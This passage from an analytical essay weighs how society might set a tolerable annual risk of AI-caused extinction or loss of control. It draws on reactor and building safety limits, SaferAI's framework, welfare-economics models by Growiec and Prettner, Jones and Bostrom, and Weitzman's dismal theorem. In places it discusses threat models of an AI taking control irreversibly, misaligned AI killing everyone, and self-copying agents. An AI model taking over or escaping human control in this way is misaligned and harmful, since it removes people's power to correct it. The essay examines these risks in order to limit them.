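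A meltdown is severe damage to the core, and regulators allow it to be 10 to 1,000 times as likely as Russell's starting points. His figure of 1 in 10 million matches only the French and Russian limit for a large release of radioactive material. Dividing the American limit for core damage by 10 to 100, as he did with his own starting point in the interview, would give a tolerance for extinction of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year.

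The limits also do not vary neatly with the number of deaths. The failure probability that European codes allow for a concert hall is a hundred times lower than the one French rules allow for a reactor core. This makes sense because a damaged core often stays inside its containment building, whereas a falling roof lands on the audience. The brake limit is per hour and the concert hall limit is per year, so the brake limit looks ten times stricter if we compare the numbers directly. For someone who drives 300 hours a year, however, the brake limit comes to about 3 in a million a year, which is 30 times looser than the concert hall limit.

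The American limit on core damage comes from a policy that a nuclear plant should add less than 0.1% to the background risk of death from accidents or cancer. Analysts turned this into absolute numbers using American data from the 1980s, and regulators have not updated them since. The same policy suggests a stricter asteroid test. If AI could add no more than 0.1% to a natural extinction risk of 10^-8 to 10^-9 a year, its limit would be 10^-11 to 10^-12 a year.

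These industries also tolerate accidents partly because they can recover from them. With about 440 reactors in the world, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on each reactor's chance of core damage allows one core-damage accident every 23 years on average. After an accident, regulators investigate and tighten the rules, which makes a fairly high tolerance easier to accept. They could not do this after an event that killed everyone or permanently removed people's power to change anything.

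### SaferAI's proposal

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, relies less on figures borrowed from other hazardous activities. It defines risk tolerance as the total level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, to be expressed in the long run as probability multiplied by severity. Until analysts can quantify severity properly, it proposes a maximum probability for a harm described in words, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This format would suit permanent disempowerment, though the paper gives no figure for loss of control.

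They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Without regulation, a developer should consult the public, publish its own tolerance, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. Under this proposal, a company that wanted to accept, say, a 1% yearly risk of losing control would have to justify that choice.

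The developer then has to translate its tolerance into things it can measure. Campos and colleagues pair an indicator of danger, usually a model's test score, with an indicator of how well the safeguards work. In a fictional example, a model that solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Any two of the tolerance, the test score and the safeguards determine the third. If the developer cannot achieve the required safeguards, it must pause development. Campos and colleagues admit that current methods cannot yet establish these links rigorously. They also say that nobody has demonstrated a way to give strong assurance about models that could themselves cause serious harm, and this second gap matters most for loss of control.

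We can use their example to work out the tolerance for extinction if the product of probability and severity stays fixed. A 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage is an expected loss of $5 million a year. Dividing that by the roughly $550 trillion at which Stix and colleagues valued extinction gives a tolerance of about 1 in 110 million a year. This is almost exactly Russell's figure, but only by coincidence, since it depends on valuing each life at less than $70,000. With the British value for a prevented death, the tolerance would be more than twenty times lower.

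SaferAI's tolerance covers the total risk, so companies would also have to share it. If five developers each used all of it, together they would create up to five times the risk that society had agreed to. Campos and colleagues do not say how to divide the tolerance among developers.

### Scaling a limit up to eight billion deaths

Suppose that a regulator allows a yearly chance of 1 in a million, or 10^-6, of an accident that kills 1,000 people. To extend this to other numbers of deaths, it needs a rule for how quickly the limit falls. If the limit for N₀ deaths is p₀, a simple rule for N deaths is:

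p = p₀ × (N₀/N)^a

The exponent a expresses how much stricter the regulator is about larger accidents. With a = 1, expected loss stays constant, which is the principle behind part of the US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for dams. With a = 2, the limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, as under the Dutch nuclear rule.

Eight billion is eight million times 1,000. With a = 1, the limit for extinction is therefore 10^-6 divided by eight million, or about 1.3 × 10^-13 a year. With a = 2, we divide by eight million twice and get about 1.6 × 10^-20 a year. The next table compares these limits with the other borrowed figures, using today's population throughout.

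| Origin of the figure | Tolerance for extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | 3 × 10^-6 for one test | 24,000 |
| Russell's comparison with meltdowns | 10^-8 to 10^-9 a year | 80 to 8 a year |
| Limit for 1,000 deaths, constant expected loss | 1.3 × 10^-13 a year | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Kent's derivation from radiation policy | 10^-15 a year | 1 in 125,000 years |
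| Limit for 1,000 deaths, falling with the square | 1.6 × 10^-20 a year | 1 in 8 billion years |

The two scaled limits start from the same rule for the same accident but differ by a factor of eight million, so the choice of exponent matters as much here as it did when the Dutch line was extended. Studying how regulators treat real accidents could narrow the range of the exponent, but the limit would still be very uncertain. Each increase of 0.1 in the exponent makes the limit for extinction about five times stricter, so even knowing that the exponent was between 1 and 1.2 would leave the limit uncertain by a factor of 24.

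In the formula, the exponent has to be between about 0.3 and 0.4 for Russell's limit to fall from 10^-6 at 1,000 deaths to 10^-8 or 10^-9 at eight billion. Each tenfold rise in deaths would then make the limit only two to three times stricter, so the regulator would accept a much larger expected loss from extinction than from an ordinary disaster. Russell's limit is lenient by the standards of the industries he cites, although it sounds severe.

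The borrowed figures are still useful despite their spread. Even Compton's limit, the loosest in the table, is about 30,000 times lower than the 10% chance of catastrophe that some AI company heads have given. Anyone who accepts any of these comparisons has to conclude that a risk of that size is intolerable, even without settling on an exact threshold. But the comparisons do not help in choosing between 10^-8 and 10^-13, and a developer whose own estimate fell between the two could pick whichever analogy allowed it to continue.

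Very strict limits have a different weakness, which is that no test of an AI system could show directly that a risk is below 10^-13 a year. A law that demanded this would encourage companies to reach the number through elaborate argument. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* ends by warning against this and favors abundant caution over "fake low probabilities". For the colliders, Kent proposed agreeing on acceptable bounds well before any experiment, in debates that included experts with no stake in it. For AI, that would mean fixing the tolerance before a company knows what risk it needs to justify.

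## Taking a tolerance from expected benefits or from public opinion

Comparisons with reactors and asteroids leave out what people hope to gain from AI. Economists include the gain by imagining a planner who wants the best for everyone and must choose between building an AI system that might kill everybody and never building it. The tolerance is the probability of extinction at which the planner finds the two choices equally good, since the planner would accept any smaller risk.

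### The indifference calculation

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) analyze this choice for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that without it, consumption would grow by 1.75% a year, roughly its historical rate. With it, growth could approach the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, and they try rates from 5% to 40%.

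They measure how much people benefit from consumption C with a standard utility function:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

The parameter θ is risk aversion. At θ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1) however rich people become. The planner adds up utility over all future years, giving less weight to later ones at a discount rate ρ. Call the total W₀ without AI and W_A with AI that stays aligned. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies at once and the total is zero. The planner is therefore indifferent when (1 − p) × W_A = W₀, which gives

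p = 1 − W₀/W_A.

In the paper's central case, with a risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and 30% growth, the tolerance is 0.28%. One passage mistakenly gives it as 0.0028%, but the table has 0.0028 as a fraction, and the discussion and formula both give 0.28%. A 0.28% chance of killing eight billion people means about 22 million expected deaths. Spread over a century, the risk would be about 1 in 36,000 a year, or 2,800 times Russell's looser limit.

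The next table changes one assumption of the central case at a time.

| Change to the central case | Tolerated risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28% |
| Growth with AI of 5% | 0.11% |
| Growth with AI of 40% | 0.30% |
| Discount rate of 0.2% | 0.08% |
| Discount rate of 5% | 0.28% |
| Risk aversion of 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| Risk aversion of 1 | 45% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 0.00115% |

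Risk aversion matters far more than the other two. Between θ = 1 and θ = 2 the tolerance falls by a factor of about 40,000, while varying the growth rate across its whole range changes it by less than a factor of three. The ceiling on utility explains this. At θ = 1.5 the ceiling is 2, and Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people today are already at 1.99. AI can add almost nothing to that, so even infinitely fast growth would justify a risk of only 0.36%.

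How close people are to the ceiling depends on the level of consumption at which utility is zero. Growiec and Prettner set that level at C = 1, which they treat as bare subsistence, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times as high. The 47,000 looks like a figure in dollars a year, which would make C = 1 one dollar a year. With θ = 1.5, one more year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, so someone who spends £20,000 a year would value it at £8.6 million. By comparison, the £1.65 million that HSE allowed for preventing a death comes to about £41,000 a year when spread over 40 years of life.

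If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption at every level of risk aversion, the same formula gives tolerances of 59%, 16% and 8% for θ of 1, 1.5 and 2. Risk aversion still changes the tolerance, but only by a factor of seven or eight. The 0.28% figure is so low mostly because its starting point puts an implausibly high value on life.

The 0.28% figure also does not limit loss of control. It applies only to the chance that the AI is misaligned and kills everyone after taking over. Growiec and Prettner think that growth this fast would require an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back, and they expect the takeover to be irreversible. Even in their best outcome, people permanently lose control to a system that happens to look after them, so loss of control has probability 1 under the International AI Safety Report's definition.

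A planner who tolerates a risk may still want to spend heavily on reducing it. With θ = 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction rather than go without AI. But if safety could be bought, they would permanently give up 87.5% of all consumption to remove a 10% chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and their conclusion doesn't depend on a low tolerance for risk.

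### Jones on when to stop

The 0.28% figure applies if the whole risk arrives at the moment of takeover. Growiec and Prettner also model AI that starts out aligned but cannot adjust its aims, and so kills everyone 50 years later. In the central case, the planner would accept a 1.2% chance of that on top of a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction. If the yearly risk kept rising without limit as people grew richer, the planner would never build the AI. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when rapid progress should continue and when it should stop. In one version of the problem, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction, and the planner decides how long to keep using it.

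We can solve a simplified form by hand. One more year of AI permanently raises consumption by the growth rate g and brings a chance δ of losing everything. Continuing is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than g/δ years of consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Suppose it is worth six at the start. With θ = 1, this value rises by 0.1 a year and reaches ten after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%. With θ = 2, the value rises much faster, and the planner stops after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of 4.4%.

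Both totals are high by the standards of other industries, even though the planner in this example puts a reasonable price on life. The yearly risk is fixed at 1%, and the planner controls only how many years it lasts.

Jones also considers AI that cures diseases and lowers ordinary death rates, which greatly raises the accepted risk. When θ is above 1, the benefit of more income has an upper limit, but extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would destroy. If a successful launch would raise a person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, they would break even in expected years at a 50% chance of immediate death, even with no rise in income.

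### Bostrom's count of the deaths from delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He bases his case mainly on longer lives, though he expects them to be better too. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

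In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If p is the risk of extinction, launching at once raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any p below 97%.

The 97% is a break-even point for life expectancy, and Bostrom does not propose it as a limit for regulators. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The break-even risk also depends heavily on the size of the benefits and how they are discounted. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, 44% with the full 1,400 years and a 3% discount rate, and about 15% with the 20-year gain and the 3% discount rate.

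Bostrom then allows for delay, during which safety research reduces the risk but people keep dying. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk is 20% today and research cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait without discounting is eight months, when the risk is still almost 19%. He finds long waits worthwhile only when the initial risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor nearly useless. Many of his more detailed models favour moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn most from studying the finished system.

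These short waits are partly due to a simplification. To give everyone an average of 40 more years, Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That is 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, more than three times the number he cites. The real death rate is lower now and will rise as today's population ages, so his model overstates how many people would die in the first few years of waiting. If we put the actual rate of about 0.8% into his formula, the best wait in the example rises from eight months to 11 years. That overcorrects, because a constant 0.8% rate would give today's population another 130 years of life on average, but it shows how much the best wait depends on when people would otherwise die.

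His measure also ignores how a gamble distributes deaths. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can be read more generally as the expected fraction of the population that dies. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, under the simple model, killing 97% of people for certain would then be an improvement if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years. Later versions of Bostrom's model add diminishing returns to extra years and give more weight to people who are worse off, but a limit based on the average alone would still allow this.

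### Whose welfare counts, and which benefits

Growiec and Prettner's planner cares about future people but discounts their welfare by 3% a year, so the welfare of people living a century from now counts about 5% as much as ours. The planner would therefore also accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. Welfare after that date makes up only 0.28% of the discounted total, equal to the chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept.

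Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the tolerance. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% cuts the tolerance from 0.28% to 0.08% when θ = 1.5, but raises it from 45% to 88% when θ = 1. With θ = 1.5, utility has a ceiling that people would slowly approach even without AI. AI would bring them there sooner, but extinction would lose all the later centuries. With θ = 1, utility has no ceiling, so the world with AI stays ahead forever, and a lower discount rate makes that lead worth more. Someone who wants to protect future generations therefore has to decide how much those generations would gain from extreme wealth before knowing whether to set a stricter tolerance.

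Even a modest concern for future people changes Bostrom's result. Another reader reran Bostrom's timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the example with a 20% initial risk, this sacrifice allows a wait of almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%.

If only the survival of humanity mattered, other extinction risks, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, would be a reason to launch AI sooner, but ordinary deaths would not, because new people are born. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these other extinction risks against the risk of launching AI. In the model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by proportionally more than the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that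 yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about 0.1%. Binder was surprised how easily launch risks of a few percent could turn out to be rational. That result needs fairly high background risks. If asteroids were the only other risk, at 10^-8 a year or less, almost any progress in safety would justify waiting.

All of these calculations rightly count the benefits only if alignment succeeds, but they consider few outcomes between success and extinction. An AI system could leave people alive without bringing 30% growth or 1,400-year lives, or could bring these benefits only to a small group. If only half of the outcomes in which people survive delivered the growth, Growiec and Prettner's tolerance would fall from 0.28% to 0.14%. Bostrom's break-even point would fall only from 97% to 94%, because he assumes such a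 large gain.

The comparison also assumes that the alternative is having no such AI. Several of Bostrom's readers objected that medical research, narrower AI tools or freezing the dead for later revival might provide part of the benefit with less danger. A developer should be allowed to claim only the gain over the best safer alternative. For example, if ordinary medicine raised average remaining life from 40 to 60 years, the break-even point with discounting would fall from 44% to 34%.

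A tolerance derived from benefits is therefore a poor fixed limit. With θ = 1, raising the growth forecast from 5% to 40% raises the tolerance from 9% to 53%, and many of the forecasts come from the companies that want to build the systems. Growiec and Prettner add that the few people who actually decide, such as the heads of AI companies, are probably less risk-averse than most people. Some of them have put the risk of catastrophe between 10% and 25%, which would be tolerable with θ = 1 but is 36 to 90 times the limit with θ = 1.5.

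### Asking people what they would accept

A regulator could avoid choosing a value for θ by asking the public what risk of extinction it would accept. This differs from asking how likely people think extinction is, since someone who puts it at 5% may be unwilling to accept even 0.01%. Neither Growiec and Prettner nor Bostrom uses either kind of poll about AI. They take their figures for risk aversion from studies of how individuals handle money and health, which are only indirect evidence of people's attitudes to extinction risk.

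One such study asked about time rather than risk. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to be in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, and those still alive a year later would give up even less. Bostrom cites this as evidence that old people value extra years, which supports his case for longer lives. But it also suggests that people who are ill and near the end of life, whom he expects to favour an early launch, are reluctant to trade their remaining time for better health.

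Bostrom doubts that many people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, but in his simplest model that bet is fair. Even when he allows for diminishing returns to extra years, using a typical figure from health economics, his model implies that a person should accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan. If most people would refuse that too, surveys might produce much lower tolerances than his models.

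People's stated preferences may also differ from what their own life expectancy would suggest. On Bostrom's account, the Swedish statistician Haggstrom, at 58, has more reason than younger people to favour speed. But in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

A useful survey question would also have to describe a risk that everyone shares, instead of asking what chance of death respondents would accept for themselves. If eight billion people each had an operation with a 5% chance of death, about 400 million would die and humanity would survive. If everyone shared a single 5% risk, the expected number of deaths would be the same, but there would be a 5% chance that everyone dies. Growiec and Prettner cite work in evolutionary economics arguing that people should be more averse to such shared risks than to equivalent separate ones. They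 also see pressure in the other direction, since competition may push the people in charge to gamble, and they leave open how individual attitudes to risk combine into one for humanity.

The survey question would also need to state a period, like any tolerance, and describe the benefits. Bostrom's break-even point ranges from 15% to 97% depending on the length of life offered and the discount rate, so respondents told about cures for ageing might reasonably accept a much higher risk than those told about faster economic growth.

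The regulator would then have to combine the answers. Suppose that 60 of 100 people answer zero, 30 answer one in a million, and ten answer 10%. The average is about 1%, and the median is zero. If the regulator used the average, the ten most risk-tolerant respondents would set the limit. If it used the median, it would have to explain what zero tolerance could mean for a technology whose risk nobody can eliminate.

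## Whether any nonzero tolerance for extinction makes sense

Russell's remark that the acceptable risk of extinction is probably zero could mean that any other figure is too high. Some critics go further and claim that no figure above zero is meaningful. They argue that the loss is too large or too uncertain to use in a calculation, or that nobody has the right to choose a number on everyone's behalf. If they are right, a regulator cannot derive a meaningful threshold above zero from either reactor limits or expected benefits.

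### Infinite expected loss

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) measure a harm by the destruction it causes, added up over however long that destruction lasts. A flood does finite harm because people rebuild, but extinction is permanent, so they treat its harm as infinite. Any nonzero probability of infinite harm gives an infinite expected harm, and they conclude that no gain can make up for it, since gains are finite. When the harm is infinite, they call a risk that might be above zero "ill-defined mathematically".

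If extinction is treated as an infinite loss, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it has the same expected loss as a one-in-two chance. A regulator that looked only at expected loss could not draw a line between them, and would have no reason to reward safety work that cut the risk from one in two to one in a trillion. Almost everyone would prefer the smaller chance, which is a better reason to distrust the calculation than to give up on thresholds.

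The regulator could keep treating extinction as an infinite loss and compare probabilities directly, since the less likely of two equal losses is better. But then a developer should keep lowering the risk whatever the cost, and the regulator has no stopping point. Taleb and colleagues, however, describe a rise in the probability of ruin from 10^-40 to 10^-30 as "not quite worrisome", and they treat some natural risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. In effect, they have a tolerance above 10^-30, which they do not specify.

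The claim that extinction would be an infinite loss is also doubtful. Taleb and colleagues point out that a gambler who keeps taking a small risk of losing everything will eventually lose everything. At 1 in 10,000 each time, the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 rounds and 99% after 46,000. The same reasoning applies to humanity without AI. If asteroids, pandemics and wars together carry a constant yearly chance of ending humanity, its expected future is one divided by that chance, which is 1,000 years at 1 in 1,000 and 100 million years at 1 in 100 million. Losing either future is a finite loss. The loss becomes infinite only if the yearly danger falls fast enough to give humanity some chance of lasting forever, for example by halving every century. That is possible, but a ban on all nonzero tolerances would then depend on an optimistic forecast.

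The gambler's problem does rule out setting a tolerance for each new model without limiting the number of models. A limit on the total risk avoids this. Suppose governments limited the combined risk from all AI developers to 1 in 10,000 in the first decade and halved the limit every decade after that. The total allowed risk would never exceed 2 in 10,000, however long people kept building AI.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

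An expected loss can be infinite even without assuming that the harm lasts forever. Weitzman (2009) proved such a result, the "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The theorem concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. A tail is fat if probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that leaves people with a tenth of their present consumption, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that leaves them with a hundredth, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that leaves them with a thousandth, and so on. With a risk aversion of 2, and present consumption counted as 1, these disasters reduce utility by 9, 99 and 999 units. Multiplying by their probabilities gives expected losses of 0.09, 0.099 and 0.0999. Each further disaster adds about 0.1, so the total expected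 loss grows without limit. If each disaster were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the expected losses would be 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.001, and the total would settle at about 0.1. Which result holds depends on the probabilities of the most extreme disasters, which nobody has ever observed.

Weitzman showed why it is hard to rule out a fat tail. He started with a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, and assumed that people must estimate its width from a limited number of observations, so it may be wider than it looks. Allowing for this uncertainty turns the normal distribution into one with a fat tail. As disasters get worse, their probability then falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit of consumption rises, so the expected value of that unit is infinite. More observations never fully solve the problem, because they mostly provide information about the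 middle of the distribution.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a floor below which consumption cannot fall, to represent the death of civilisation. He tied the floor to the amount people would pay to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. If they value avoiding catastrophe at 100 times a year's consumption, roughly what people seem to place on their own lives, the floor is 1% of present consumption. If they value it at 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. His theorem is that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as the value placed on avoiding catastrophe rises. The answer is therefore finite for any given value, but it depends on what civilisation is worth, which nobody knows with any precision.

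Weitzman was writing about global warming, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among a few other catastrophes that might be comparable. He thought climate change was the most critical of them, but admitted this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". His test was how much people know about the danger. Astronomers know the orbits of asteroids and how often large ones have hit the Earth, so the small probability of an impact is fairly well established. There are no such records for loss of control over AI, so by Weitzman's test it belongs with climate change.

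This still does not show that losses from AI have a fat tail. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a simple model in which some quantity, such as the computing power given to a system, varies randomly around a critical point. Below that point there is no loss, and above it the system jumps to a harmful state. Under certain assumptions about the random variation, the losses have a fat tail. But Perrier used no data and assumed both that the jump occurs and that losses can grow without limit, so the model shows only that a fat tail is possible.

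### Putting a cap on the loss

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem's infinite expected loss requires both a fat enough tail and a utility that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He finds the second assumption unrealistic. It implies, for example, that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^-1,000,000. Nordhaus argues that societies do tolerate a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would be ruinously expensive, so the loss should be extremely large but finite.

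Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, agrees that the loss needs a limit, and points out that its expected value is then finite even if the tail is fat. With a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify spending more on prevention than a fat-tailed one, for instance if it assigns a higher probability to mid-sized disasters.

Capping the loss from extinction gives an answer, but the answer depends on the cap. If extinction costs $550 trillion, as Stix and colleagues estimated, then deflecting the asteroid is worth $10 trillion only if the chance of a collision is above 1.8%. If extinction costs a thousand times as much, deflection is worth that price at any chance above 1 in 55,000. Weitzman (2009) had already made this point in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, his answer to an earlier version of Nordhaus's criticism. He wrote that the only limit on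 the loss was a very big number, something like "the value of statistical civilization as we have known it". He added that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same kind of utility function, so if it gave absurd results for extreme disasters, those models were in doubt too.

Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the expected loss need not be infinite, and Weitzman is right that the finite figure is partly arbitrary. Their disagreement matters less for a threshold than for a cost-benefit analysis. A threshold on the chance that everyone dies covers a single event, so the regulator doesn't have to add up losses along a tail. The tail is a much greater problem if the threshold covers loss of control in general, from a costly disruption upwards, and the regulator tries to express it as an expected loss.

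Nordhaus also argued that an infinite expected loss need not affect a decision. If an asteroid were too large to deflect, its expected loss would be the same whatever people did, so they could ignore it when comparing their options. This argument is little help with AI, because releasing a system may change the chance of the worst outcomes. Nordhaus also found that past collapses in consumption did not have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply, but this evidence is weak because a historical record cannot include human extinction.

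Weitzman also criticized analysts who treat very small and uncertain probabilities as exactly zero. This is relevant to systems with two thresholds, such as the British one. A lower threshold, below which nobody has to spend money reducing a risk, is hard to justify for extinction, because a small and uncertain probability of an enormous loss may be the most important part of the analysis. An upper threshold does not have this problem, since banning risks above a limit does not imply that the risks below it are negligible. An upper limit with a duty to keep reducing the risk at every level below it would therefore make sense for extinction. How much a developer would have to spend on reducing the risk would still depend on the cap.

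### How future lives change the figure

The size of the loss also depends on whose lives count. When Kent tightened his limit from 10^-15 to 10^-22 a year to include future generations, he assumed a steady population of ten billion, lives of 100 years, and a planet habitable for another billion years. That comes to 10^17 future lives, more than ten million times the number of people alive today. He called the calculation crude and left out settlement of other planets, which would increase the number.

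The next table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The middle three rows assume 130 million births a year, and the last uses Kent's figures.

| How later lives count | Lives at stake | How much stricter the limit becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 billion | No change |
| Discounted by 3% a year | 12 billion | 1.5 times |
| Discounted by 0.2% a year | 73 billion | 9 times |
| Equally, if other dangers carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction | 138 billion | 17 times |
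| Equally, for a billion years | 10^17 | More than 10 million times |

Kent favoured counting future lives equally with present ones because he saw no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor. He noted that British policy on radioactive waste already gave people at any time in the future at least as much protection as people alive now. But he admitted that it is unclear who suffers the loss if future people never exist. He suggested asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die while the planet stayed habitable. The number of deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must value something beyond the people who die. Kent did not think the question had been debated widely enough to know what most people would answer.

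Because the figure can vary by a factor of ten million, nobody can claim to have calculated the correct tolerance. If a limit is based only on harm, counting future people can only add to the number of lives lost, so a limit based on people alive now is the loosest that either side of the dispute should accept. If a planner also counts benefits, caring more about the future can raise the tolerance, as it did for Growiec and Prettner's planner when risk aversion was 1.

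### Who may accept the risk for everyone else

Somebody must have the authority to adopt a threshold, however carefully it is derived. Kent objected that the acceptable risk for collider experiments came from the personal criteria of scientists whom the laboratories had chosen to consult, and whose views might not be typical of the public or of experts on risk. Someone could go further and argue that nobody may accept any risk of extinction on behalf of people who have not agreed to it. But Kent thought policy should follow the majority's view, which allows some risk.

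If imposing a risk on people required everyone's consent, very little would be permissible. Planes fly over houses whose owners were never asked, and regulators set numerical limits on the chance that such activities will kill people, even though death is irreversible for the person killed. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists several of these limits. In the United States, a rocket launch may not expose any member of the public to a risk above 1 in a million. For people living near a plant that emits toxic air pollutants, the limit is a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000.

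These precedents show that regulators can set a number for irreversible harm without the consent of each person at risk, but they are weaker evidence about extinction. People who live near a plant can vote, sue or move away, whereas most of the people AI might kill live in countries that have no say over the companies building it. Extinction also leaves no second chance, which is an argument for a stricter number. For that reason, *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* calls for a tolerance "considerably lower" than for a collapsing skyscraper.

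A right of veto would also let someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure veto a delay. Many people think it is worse to expose someone to a risk of death than to fail to rescue them, and on that view the veto against building AI should count for more. But if the right covered every imposed risk, however small, it would also prohibit air travel. Defenders of the right therefore need some level below which an imposed risk no longer violates it, and that level is a nonzero tolerance. The demand for consent is a good argument against a number that one company or one country chooses for the whole world, but a much weaker argument against a number that governments agree on after the people at risk have had a say.

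### What a tolerance of zero would require

If a limit of zero covers only the extinction risk that AI adds, a company can meet it by not building the system. The common objection that zero risk is impossible, because asteroids already carry some risk of extinction, is correct only for a limit on the total risk from all causes.

A better objection to a zero limit is that nobody can show that an activity has exactly zero risk. Even for the colliders, where theory implied a risk of exactly zero, physicists could not be completely sure of the theory. An imaginative person could describe how a spam filter might contribute to human extinction. A regulator with a literal limit of zero would have to ban the spam filter or dismiss the story as too far-fetched, and dismissing it would amount to having an unstated tolerance. Weitzman raised the same worry about his own theorem, asking whether people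 who took it too literally would "freeze all progress".

Another reply is that not building AI may also be dangerous. Suppose other threats carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, and AI would remove them for a century. Without AI, the chance of extinction over the century is about 1%. If building AI carried a single 0.5% risk of extinction, it would halve the total. Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad and cares about nothing else should therefore tolerate some risk from AI, up to the other risk it removes. Comparing probabilities of extinction gives them a threshold, which comparing expected losses could not.

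The position of that boundary is very uncertain. If asteroids were the only other threat, with a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million, AI could remove only about a 1 in a million risk of extinction over a century. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* denies that there is any "looming existential threat against which superintelligence is our only hope". Over unlimited time, however, a constant yearly danger is certain to end humanity, so the same reasoning would justify any risk short of certainty from an AI system that permanently removed that danger. This is an odd conclusion to draw from the premise that extinction is infinitely bad, and it ignores the option of building the system later, when it might be safer. Binder's model makes the relevant comparison, between how much another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI and how much risk other dangers would pose during that year.

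People who say they would accept zero risk of extinction may mean something less literal, such as that no amount of wealth or extra life would persuade them to gamble with everyone's survival. A regulator could act on that view by ignoring those benefits and allowing AI that poses some risk of extinction only if it reduced the total risk of extinction.

### Rules that do without a number

Taleb and colleagues would replace a numerical threshold with a burden of proof. If an activity might cause harm that is both irreversible and widespread, the people proposing it must show with near-certainty that it is safe before anyone may go ahead. For everything else, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Analysts decide which rule applies by looking at whether the harm could spread through a whole system, without needing to estimate its probability. Taleb and colleagues would allow small-scale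 nuclear power, because the damage from an accident is local, but would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross with wild plants. By the same reasoning, they would presumably restrict AI agents that can copy themselves between computers.

Weitzman had already reached the opposite conclusion about genetically modified crops. He thought a disaster was extremely unlikely because natural selection had tried countless genetic combinations over millions of years, and artificial ones were unlikely to outcompete the survivors. Engineers could also add genes that stop the crops from reproducing. He was as worried about unlimited harm as Taleb and colleagues were, but they disagreed about how plausible the path to disaster was. None of them put a figure on the risk from these crops. A rule without a number still depends on judging how plausible a disaster is, and it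 makes that judgement harder for outsiders to check.

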